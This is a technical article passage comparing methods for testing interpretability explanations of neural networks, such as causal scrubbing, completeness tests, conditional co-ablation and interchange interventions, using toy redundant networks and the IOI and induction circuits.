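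The average margin correctly gives the constant output 0%, and it does not flatten at high confidence. But omitting *c* raises the score even more with the margin than with the loss, and the margin does not reflect the mistakes that separate draws introduce into "Only *a*".

The developers' objection, that an explanation would then have to cover noise, also holds in the worked model. If a fourth component outputs *n*, which is +1 or −1 and unrelated to the label, the network's output becomes *s* + *n*. A hypothesis with *a*, *b* and *c* still describes every component that carries information about the label. Resampling *n* leaves loss recovered at 100% but lowers the output-distance score to 50%.

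It is debatable whether that matters. In a similar discussion below *Practical Pitfalls*, one side argued that an explanation need not reproduce random interference, or a heuristic that fires on some inputs without changing average performance. Such details may be a distraction if the aim is to know whether the mechanism behind a good score will work elsewhere. The other side replied that a component whose effects average out on one dataset may help or hurt performance on another, so a researcher trying to predict the model's behaviour there should want to know about it.

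The second position is stronger for redundant components, because the effects of backups and opposing components can be small or cancel out on one dataset and be large on another. But a lower output score doesn't show whether the missing part is a mechanism or noise. Since both measures come from the same scrubbed runs, reporting both takes almost no extra work, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at individual runs. Also, according to the reply in the first discussion, a circuit that does well on one metric and badly on all the others has probably overfitted to that metric.

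When the original model is perfect and the loss is squared error, a scrubbed model that scores perfectly on one measure also scores perfectly on the other, because zero loss means it gives the original outputs on every input. This was the case in the backup network, so comparing outputs would not have revealed the omission of B.

### What the induction scores measure

The most detailed series of scores is for induction in Redwood Research's two-layer, attention-only language model. Two heads in the second layer perform most of the induction. Like all attention heads, they determine where to attend by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. They then copy information, called the value, from the positions they attend to.

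*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* starts from the standard account, in which queries and values come directly from the tokens and keys come from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. The researchers scrubbed each claim separately and then all three together. They repeated this as they refined the hypothesis:

| Hypothesis about the first layer's role | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
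|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the heads' average attention to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four important heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

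The rise from 35% to 86% is real progress, but it didn't come only from adding pathways. The researchers first reached 91%, then accepted a lower score to get a more specific hypothesis. Leaving four heads unscrubbed avoids failure by making no claim about how those heads work.

These percentages also use a different baseline from the parenthesis checker's. Here 0% is the loss when the induction heads receive a random text and everything else works normally, which is 0.213. The original model's loss, 0.160, is 100%, so the scale covers a difference of 0.053. The rise from 35% to 86% corresponds to a fall in loss from about 0.194 to 0.167.

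This narrower scale is much more informative about induction because it focuses on what the induction heads contribute. If the baseline were instead shuffled labels, with a hypothetical loss of 5, disabling both heads would still leave a score of 99%, because the rest of the model predicts most of these tokens well without them. However, 86% on this scale is not comparable to the parenthesis checker's 84% or 88%.

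The choice of dataset guards against one of the distortions above. The researchers selected texts ending in a token after which induction often helps, but they did not require induction to be right every time. They wanted to explain what determines when the model uses induction, as well as how it performs it. Components that restrain induction can therefore help when it would give the wrong token, as *c* does on the broader dataset.

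The sampling is less reassuring, because a single replacement text supplied all the omitted activations in a run. Each text kept the same replacement across experiments to reduce variance. With this shared draw, omitted pathways that cancel each other would still cancel, as *b* and *c* do. The reported scores show no sign that this happened, but they can't rule it out.

### The IOI scores

Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the original IOI study, later applied causal scrubbing to its circuit. He measured what share of the logit margin between the two names survived, where 0% means the model gives the two names equal logits on average. He took the replacements from sentences with the same template but different names.

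The first experiment tested only the attention heads and their connections. It left the MLP layers intact on every path of the circuit because the original study had made no claims about them. The scrubbed model retained 50% of the original margin. The second experiment restricted the paths between the circuit's heads to direct connections but allowed more freedom in the early layers, and the scrubbed model retained 22%. The original study had reported 87% when it mean-ablated everything outside the circuit.

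Variengien gives two reasons for the gap. First, resampling does more damage than mean ablation on this task. Second, causal scrubbing tests paths instead of whole components, so it blocks routes that the explanation doesn't mention. In the earlier test, a name mover could still receive correct information from another circuit head along such a route.

The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model. With about 100 examples, though, the averages are uncertain by only about 6 points, so sampling error can't explain the shortfall from 87%.

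An average margin of 50% doesn't mean that the circuit contains half of the relevant components. In the worked model, a hypothesis with two of the three components retains either 200% of the margin or none of it, depending on which component it omits. Variengien wrote that he did not really know how to interpret his numbers. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter and can't be described succinctly. The results lowered his opinion of the explanation, but not enough for him to strongly question the paper's claims.

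### The developers' reassessment

In the discussion below Redwood Research's post, the developer who admitted to not knowing what the scores mean wrote that the biggest regret of the project was having once thought they did know. The developer would have sympathized with the view that an explanation scoring around 95% is basically correct. The actual results looked more like "partially correct", and the developer was unsure whether such explanations were nearly good enough to be useful or "so wrong as to be basically useless".

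The developer proposed still using the score to search for explanations, but judging them by what researchers can do with them, such as constructing inputs that the model gets wrong or telling which of two mechanisms produced an answer.

In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the method, still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, "by a pretty large margin". But he saw the project's main contribution as its negative results, including "mediocre results for IOI". These results helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He had come to doubt that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples, and he recommended evaluating methods by their performance on practical tasks.

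He also suggested that few others had adopted causal scrubbing because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad. Someone pointed out in reply that researchers had used it with some success on very small models. In one case, an existing explanation of how a network performs modular arithmetic held up well.

The size of the scores alone doesn't justify Shlegeris's pessimism. A low score is good evidence that a hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, because a correct and complete one would score close to 100%, but it is poor evidence of how much is missing. The hypothesis with *a* and *c* scores 0% although it lacks only one component, while "Only *a*" lacks two and scores 100%.

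A developer's comment on *Practical Pitfalls* offers another way to read the result. On this view, causal scrubbing derives one demanding prediction from a hypothesis, which is that making all the permitted replacements together will leave average performance unchanged. The hypothesis has a problem if this prediction fails, but may still be false if it succeeds. The hypothesis "only *a*" predicts the scrubbed loss correctly, but it also predicts that deleting *b* will do no harm, and a single ablation is enough to refute that.

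## Tests that expose what a passing hypothesis leaves out

Causal scrubbing never disables a component that the hypothesis includes, so it can't show what the network would do without that component. By default, it also lets omitted components that feed the same node keep cancelling each other. Other tests disable included components or disrupt this cancellation, but most of them miss at least one omission in the three worked models because each disturbs the network in only some of the possible ways.

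### Removing the same components from the circuit and the full model

A circuit is complete if it responds to the removal of its parts as the full network does. To test this, Wang and colleagues choose a set *K* of components from the circuit *C* and remove it twice. The first time, they run only what is left of the circuit, with everything outside *C* mean-ablated. The second time, they remove *K* from the full model *M* and leave the rest running. The difference in performance is the incompleteness score:

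|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

For the IOI task, *F* is the average margin between the two names. If *K* is empty, the score is the usual comparison between a circuit and its model.

The table applies the test to the worked models. Every component in them averages zero, so mean ablation sets it to 0.

| Circuit | Components removed (*K*) | Circuit's output | Full network's output |
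|---|---|---|---|
| Only P (backup network) | None | *s* | *s* |
| Only P | P | 0 | *s* |
| Only A (clipped duplicates) | A | 0 | *s* |
| Only *a* (opposing network) | None | *s* | *s* |
| Only *a* | *a* | 0 | 0 |

"Only P" matches the network until the experimenter removes P. B then supplies the answer in the full network, but the circuit has no component left to supply it. The same comparison exposes the duplicate. But "Only *a*" passes every comparison, because *K* can contain only components from the circuit, so the experimenter never removes *b* without *c*.

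A circuit with 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and each one requires two measurements over a set of sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets in three ways. They drew some at random, and they removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. They also built sets greedily, one head at a time. At each step they considered ten random heads from the rest of the circuit and kept the one that did most to expose a difference. (The printed algorithm actually picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own performance, which is not quite the same.)

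The random sets and the whole classes gave low scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy sets gave scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. One consisted of a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. Testing a few dozen arbitrary subsets can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete.

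Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's fell short by 0.46, so the simpler circuit scored better on ordinary faithfulness even though it ignored redundancy. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both the simpler circuit and the model was enough to reveal the omission, because the model kept much more of its margin than the circuit did. When a greedy search chose which heads to remove, both circuits did about equally badly.

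The whole model always passes the completeness test, so a second test is needed to rule out unnecessary components. Wang and colleagues require that, for each component in the circuit, there is some set of other components whose removal makes that component matter. For most of the backups, this set consisted of name movers and other backups.

Some later studies keep the every-subset definition, among them *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025). Others remove the whole circuit at once and make a single measurement. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, adopt this version, citing concerns that too few sampled subsets give unreliable results. It is cheap, and it does expose "Only P". But it can miss a backup if the circuit also contains something the backup needs. Suppose P and B both read the label from a third component, Q:

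Q = *s*,  P = Q,  B = Q − P,  output = P + B

The circuit {Q, P} omits B. Removing the whole circuit leaves B with no label to pass on, so the output is 0 and the circuit looks complete. Removing only P shows that the circuit is incomplete, because B then outputs *s*. The simpler IOI circuit probably has the same weakness, since it contains earlier heads that steer the backups as well as the name movers.

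Studies also differ on what the single removal should achieve. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the remaining model's accuracy should be close to zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead requires the same performance as a model with everything ablated. These standards can lead to different conclusions. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of the 26 IOI heads with their values on a sentence with three unrelated names, and the margin fell by about 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs are replaced. The larger drop from replacing only the circuit makes the circuit look better by the first standard, but by the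 second it is evidence that the circuit leaves something out.

### Removing only some of the omitted components

To detect the cancelling pair, an experimenter has to disturb the components outside the circuit separately. If *b* and *c* are both irrelevant, removing either or both should leave the output at *s*. Removing both does, as "Only *a*" predicts, but removing *b* alone gives 0 and removing *c* alone gives 2*s*.

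In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) build this requirement into the search for a network's parts. They split a model's weight matrices into many simple pieces. On any input, as few pieces as possible should be necessary, and the model should still work when the rest are partly or wholly removed in any combination. An earlier method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, samples these combinations at random. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), looks for the combinations that do the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand them. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

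Testing random subsets would soon expose the cancelling pair, because two of its four possible removals change the output. Random subsets are much less reliable when the damage depends on a particular combination. If the damage appears only when ten specific components are missing and ten others are present, about one random subset in a million would show it. A worst-case search is more likely to find the damage, though it takes more computation and can still miss the worst combination.

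VPD uses these ablations to find parts, not to check a finished explanation, and its parts are pieces of weight matrices rather than attention heads. But an experimenter could impose the same requirement on a hypothesis about heads. The blind spot would be the reverse of the completeness test's. Components in the hypothesis always stay in place, so "Only P" passes however much of B the experimenter removes, and so does a hypothesis that includes only one of the two clipped duplicates.

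### Removing the primaries first

The completeness test shows that something is missing but not what. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues introduced, searches for the missing backups. The analyst supplies a set *S* of known primaries. For every other component *u*, the method measures how much removing *u* changes the model's logits, first with *S* in place and then with *S* removed. The score is the growth in that effect:

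score(*u*) = size(*z*_S − *z*_(S and u)) − size(*z*₀ − *z*_u)

Here *z*₀ is the intact model's logits, and the other subscripts show what has been removed. The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Changes to likely tokens therefore count most, and adding the same amount to every logit is a change of size zero.

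The method needs two measurements per candidate and two that all candidates share. For the 141 IOI heads other than the name movers, that makes 284 passes over the prompts. The method doesn't need correct answers or gradients.

Gong and colleagues justify the second measurement by proving that information about each component in the intact model may not be enough. They consider three kinds of information: the component's output, how sensitive the model's output is to it, and the effect of removing it alone. The backup network is a simple example of this. The table compares B with N, an inert component that the network also adds to its output but that is always zero.

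| | B | N |
|---|---|---|
| Output in the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the network's output per unit added | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it after P | *s* | 0 |

The first three rows are identical for B and N, so any score computed from those rows gives both the same value. Conditional co-ablation distinguishes B from N. When we measure the squared change in the output, B scores 1 and N scores 0.

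The proof shows only that such cases exist, and it covers only information about one component at a time. An analyst who slightly raised P in the intact network would see B fall by the same amount while N stayed at zero. This test would miss a backup that switches on only when P's signal disappears, because small changes in P leave it off.

The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both, minus the effects of removing each alone. In the backup network, removing either component alone has no effect and removing both has effect *s*, so the entire effect is interaction. A larger set also has its own interaction, which is the part of its joint effect that smaller subsets don't account for. With three primaries, a candidate has three interactions with single primaries, three with pairs and one with all three. Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in the candidate's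 effect after removing *S* equals the sum of these seven interactions. One comparison therefore replaces a search over combinations, although interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

#### Results on the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues tested whether conditional co-ablation ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best ranking computed from the intact model, which used a gradient-based estimate, reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their effects after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their effects before the removal, gave 0.758.

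A method of this kind has an advantage because Wang and colleagues also used a conditional measurement to choose the eight backups. They measured the backups' direct effects after knocking out the name movers. A score that closely follows their criterion reached 0.971.

Two controls support the method. The first tested whether any comparable damage would reveal the backups. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in effect on the model. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40. In the second control, keeping the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling had been hiding the backups rather than creating the signal.

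A freezing experiment tested more directly whether the selected heads produce the repair. After removing the name movers, the researchers held certain heads at the outputs they had on the same prompt in the intact model. A frozen head still supplies its normal output but can't respond to the removal, much like an omitted component in a scrubbed run. In the backup network, freezing B at zero after removing P would reduce the output to zero. In GPT-2 small, freezing the eight documented backups removed 0.57 of the margin, while freezing the eight heads with the highest conditional scores removed 0.90. Freezing eight random heads removed 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The method therefore seems to have found heads that produce more of the repair than the documented backups do.

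Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and measured how closely the two drops in margin matched. This is a completeness test with one choice of *K*, except that it compares the drops instead of the final margins.

| Circuit | Gap between the two drops |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit without backups | 0.47 |
| With the eight documented backups | 0.30 |
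| With the eight highest conditional scores | 0.24 |
| With the eight largest effects after removal | 0.18 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |

Adding the selected heads halves the gap, but taking the heads with the largest effects after removal reduces it further. To show that those heads are nevertheless the wrong ones, the researchers removed the name movers together with each selected set and measured how far the result was from removing the name movers with the documented backups. The conditional selection came closer in its predicted probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.46. In the margin, however, it was still 0.99 away, not much better than the 1.24 for random heads, so the evidence is weaker than the researchers' claim of a close match suggests.

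The evidence beyond these heads is weaker still. Across twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the rank correlation between each component's conditional score and the repair it carried was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an induction circuit always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. Adding backups also doesn't necessarily make a circuit adequate. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), circuits with backups found by this method had only 10 to 14 components and fell far short of the full model.

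#### Compensation that the score misses

The score measures the size of an effect, not its direction, so it can overlook compensation that comes from weaker opposition. If removing a head changes a logit by 1 in the intact model and by 0.2 after the primaries are removed, the squared effect falls from 1 to 0.04 and the head gets a negative score. It gets this score even if it opposed the right answer and its weaker opposition helped preserve the behaviour. The negative name movers, which appear to account for much of the compensation on the IOI task, change in roughly this way.

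Additive components also score zero. In the opposing network, *b* scores zero because removing it changes the output by *s* whether or not *a* is present. Removing *b* alone is enough to find it, so the two methods complement each other.

Even some documented backups don't behave as the method requires. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each head's effect on the margin changed when they replaced the name movers' outputs. Head 10.2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect as before. These three may be closer to weak duplicates that add to the answer whether or not the name movers' outputs are replaced. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a different replacement and a different measure of effect from Gong and colleagues, so their results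 don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a conditional test can miss a head that another method classes as a backup.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Most circuit searches start with a clean run on a normal input. They replace one activation with its value on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with other names, and keep the connection if the output changes. The reverse experiment starts with the corrupted run and restores one clean activation. Chen and colleagues combine the two to separate three ways in which a component can use its inputs. They call these logic gates:

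| Gate | What the receiving component needs | Corrupt one input in a clean run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All its inputs | Large effect | No effect |
| OR | Any one input | No effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Each input adds its share | Partial effect | Partial effect |

Connections found only by corruption belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The approach roughly doubles the computation a search needs but avoids testing combinations.

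Searches for small, accurate circuits lose duplicates. To reproduce the output, a circuit needs every input of an AND or ADDER gate but only one input of an OR gate, so a search that favors fewer connections removes the other OR inputs. The input it keeps may depend on the search order or the random starting point.

Chen and colleagues added the restoration step to three search methods and tested them on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing ordinary ones with the same number of connections, which suggests that the combined circuits had captured more of the duplicates. The combined circuits also varied less between repeated searches. On the IOI task with 5,000 connections, the average difference between two circuits fell by about 510 connections with one method, 127 with another and 14.5 with the third. Also on IOI, the inputs of an OR gate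 came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while those of an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions, as one would expect if the OR gates represent redundancy.

The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. The classification also depends on how many connections each search keeps. If one search keeps many more than the other, the method misclassifies ADDER connections as AND or OR. The researchers therefore keep the same number from each search, but the proportions of the three gates still vary with the search method, so they don't reliably describe the network.

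The apparent gate type also depends on the choice of corruption. In the clipped duplicate network, setting one copy to zero has no effect, and restoring one copy when both are zero recovers the full output, as in an OR gate. If the corrupted input instead has the opposite label, corrupting one copy moves the output from *s* to 0, and restoring one when both are corrupted moves it from −*s* to 0, so the same pair looks like an ADDER.

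#### Interaction terms

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a formula for the gap between corruption and restoration. For any component,

effect of corrupting it = effect of restoring it + interaction

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is negative for an input to an OR gate, positive for an input to an AND gate and zero for an ADDER.

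On the IOI task, restoring name mover head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the margin by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting that head in a clean run lowers the margin by only 0.29, so the interaction is −2.28. Ranking heads by the effect of corrupting them, rather than restoring them, moves 9.9 from first to twelfth and the four backup heads most like name movers from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

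Ranking heads by restoration has the opposite problem, because restoring one step of a chain has little effect while the other steps are still corrupted. All nine heads that detect the repeated name, or help other heads detect it, rank in the top 26 by corruption, but only one of them does by restoration.

The sign of the interaction isn't enough to identify a head's role. It is positive for the heads that detect repetition but also for the negative name movers, which work against the answer. The size of the interaction also depends on how the input is corrupted. The correlation between the rankings by corruption and by restoration is 0.92 when the experimenter only swaps the two names in the sentence, but 0.51 when the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names.

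Neither procedure finds the backup network's components when the experimenter replaces whole outputs. If P receives the opposite label in a clean run, B corrects it. If the experimenter restores P in a corrupted run, B cancels the restored value, so the network's output stays wrong. B is zero on both inputs, so swapping its value changes nothing. These effects are all zero, as are the interactions with the rest of the network. Only replacing the outputs of P and B together shows the dependence, because the network's output then moves from *s* to −*s*.

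A search over connections, as in Chen and colleagues' work, would do slightly better. Changing only the copy of P that goes directly to the output does have an effect, because B still receives the original value, so its output doesn't change. But a search that works backwards from the output would first discard B's connection to the output, which always carries zero, and then everything that feeds B, leaving "Only P".

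### Letting an opponent add detail

Redwood Research knew that false hypotheses could pass causal scrubbing and suspected that no efficient procedure could reject all of them. In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, they propose a contest, crediting much of the idea to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). One side offers a hypothesis, and an opponent may add detail to it. If some addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something that matters.

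The two sides' hypotheses have to combine into one that preserves everything either side considers important. Redwood Research define the combined hypothesis as allowing one activation to replace another only if both hypotheses allow it, so adding detail can only rule out replacements. If a component is unimportant under one hypothesis but represents the label under the other, the combined hypothesis allows replacements only from inputs with the same label.

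In the opposing network, "Only *a*" scores 100% because *b* and *c* share a random input and cancel. The table shows what an opponent can achieve by claiming that *b*, *c* or both represent the label. The result depends on whether the first side claims that *b* and *c* share an input or they share it only by default.

| Opponent's addition | Shared draw is only a default | First side claims that *b* and *c* belong together |
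|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| *b* represents the label | 126% | 100% |
| *c* represents the label | 0% | 100% |
| Both represent the label | 100% | 100% |

In the middle column, adding only one member of the pair separates it from the other, and the score changes sharply. Adding both restores the original score, so an opponent who always added everything at once would miss the problem. In the last column, the combined hypothesis keeps *b* and *c* on the same input, so requiring the right label for one also ensures it for the other.

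In the contest Redwood Research envisages, terms start with separate draws, so "Only *a*" would start at 63%. To reach 100%, its defender would have to state that *b* and *c* belong together. This would make the cancellation part of the explanation, but the contest would still not show that the network fails without *b*.

An opponent could also expose the omitted duplicate, because adding it to the hypothesis raises the score from 75% to 100%. The dormant backup can't be exposed this way. B outputs zero on every input in the dataset, so restricting which inputs may replace it changes nothing. The contest also doesn't expose every case of averaging. In the example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* in which a model adds 2 to a correct sum, the average error is 2 whether or not the last number can be replaced. Opposite changes cancel under any restriction, so adding detail to the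 hypothesis can't change the average.

A more serious gap in the proposal is that each side can rewrite the model as any graph that gives the same results, and the two graphs may not fit together. In an easy case, one side writes the network as *a* + (*b* − *c*) and the other as (*a* − *c*) + *b*. Both can switch to a graph with *a*, *b* and *c* as separate nodes and compare swaps there. For other pairs of graphs, there may be no known way to merge them, which leaves the combined hypothesis undefined. When Redwood Research published the proposal in 2022, ARC had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it. Redwood Research called it "a pretty bad problem" because such rewriting is important in practice.

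They also didn't know how to reward specific explanations or keep the results of such a contest understandable to people. They reported no experiments with the method and gave no procedure for finding the most damaging addition, so the amount of computation it needs is unknown.

### Predicting how the output changes

Unlike causal scrubbing, the causal abstraction framework of Geiger and colleagues lets an experimenter make a replacement that should change the output and check whether it changes as predicted. In this test, called an interchange intervention, the experimenter takes two inputs and uses the interpretation to predict the output for the first input when one feature has its value from the second. They then run the network on the first input, replace the activation of the component that supposedly represents the feature with its activation on the second input, and compare the network's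 output with the prediction.

For the worked models, suppose that the first input has the label *s* and the second has the opposite label.

| Hypothesis | Component transferred | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only P | P | −*s* | *s* |
| P and B, with the connection from P to B | P | *s* | *s* |
| Only A (clipped duplicates) | A | −*s* | 0 |
| Only *a* | *a* | −*s* | −*s* |
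| Only *a* | *b* | *s* | −*s* |

The first two rows distinguish between explanations that both score 100% under causal scrubbing. If P alone determined the output, giving P the opposite label would reverse the answer. But in the actual network, B corrects the change, and only the hypothesis that describes B's dependence on P predicts this.

The last two rows show why the experimenter must also transfer the components that are irrelevant under a hypothesis. "Only *a*" correctly predicts what happens to the output when *a* changes, but wrongly predicts that the output stays the same when *b* changes.

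Each comparison takes only two runs of the network, one to obtain the activation and one to insert it. The number of comparisons grows quickly if the experimenter transfers several features at once, since *n* features have 2ⁿ combinations. But transferring one feature at a time may not be enough. If the answer is the majority vote of three clipped duplicates, changing any one of them leaves the output at *s*, so each looks irrelevant by itself, even though changing two reverses the answer.

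Interchange interventions also require a more complete hypothesis than causal scrubbing does. For causal scrubbing, the experimenter only has to claim that both duplicates represent the label, because the test never gives them conflicting labels. To predict the output when A and B carry different labels, the experimenter also has to specify how the network combines them.

But like causal scrubbing, these interventions insert only values that the components produce on real inputs. If the backup responded only to a missing signal, "Only P" would correctly predict a reversed answer. The clipped and the averaging duplicates still give identical outputs.
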